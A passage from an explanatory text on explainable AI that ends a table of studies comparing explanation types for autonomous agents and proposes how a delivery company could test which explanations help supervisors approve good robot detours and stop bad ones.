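| Attribution, decision trees and counterfactuals | *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* | Counterfactuals did best |
| Full and contrastive explanations of an agent's actions | Winikoff | Contrastive ones raised trust, with little difference in felt understanding |
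| The same explanations in a dashboard and a chat | He and colleagues | No significant difference in accuracy |
| All four types on one autonomous system | None of these studies | – |

The missing comparison of the four types would be hard to make fairly, because they answer different questions and a conversational explanation can contain any of the other three.

A delivery company could still find out which combination helps its supervisors by showing them recorded detours, including some caused by cut-outs and coats, and giving each group a different set of explanations. One group should see only the camera image and the score, because explanations are worth the reading time only if supervisors do better with them than without them. The company should then report separately how many good detours each group approved and how many bad ones it stopped.
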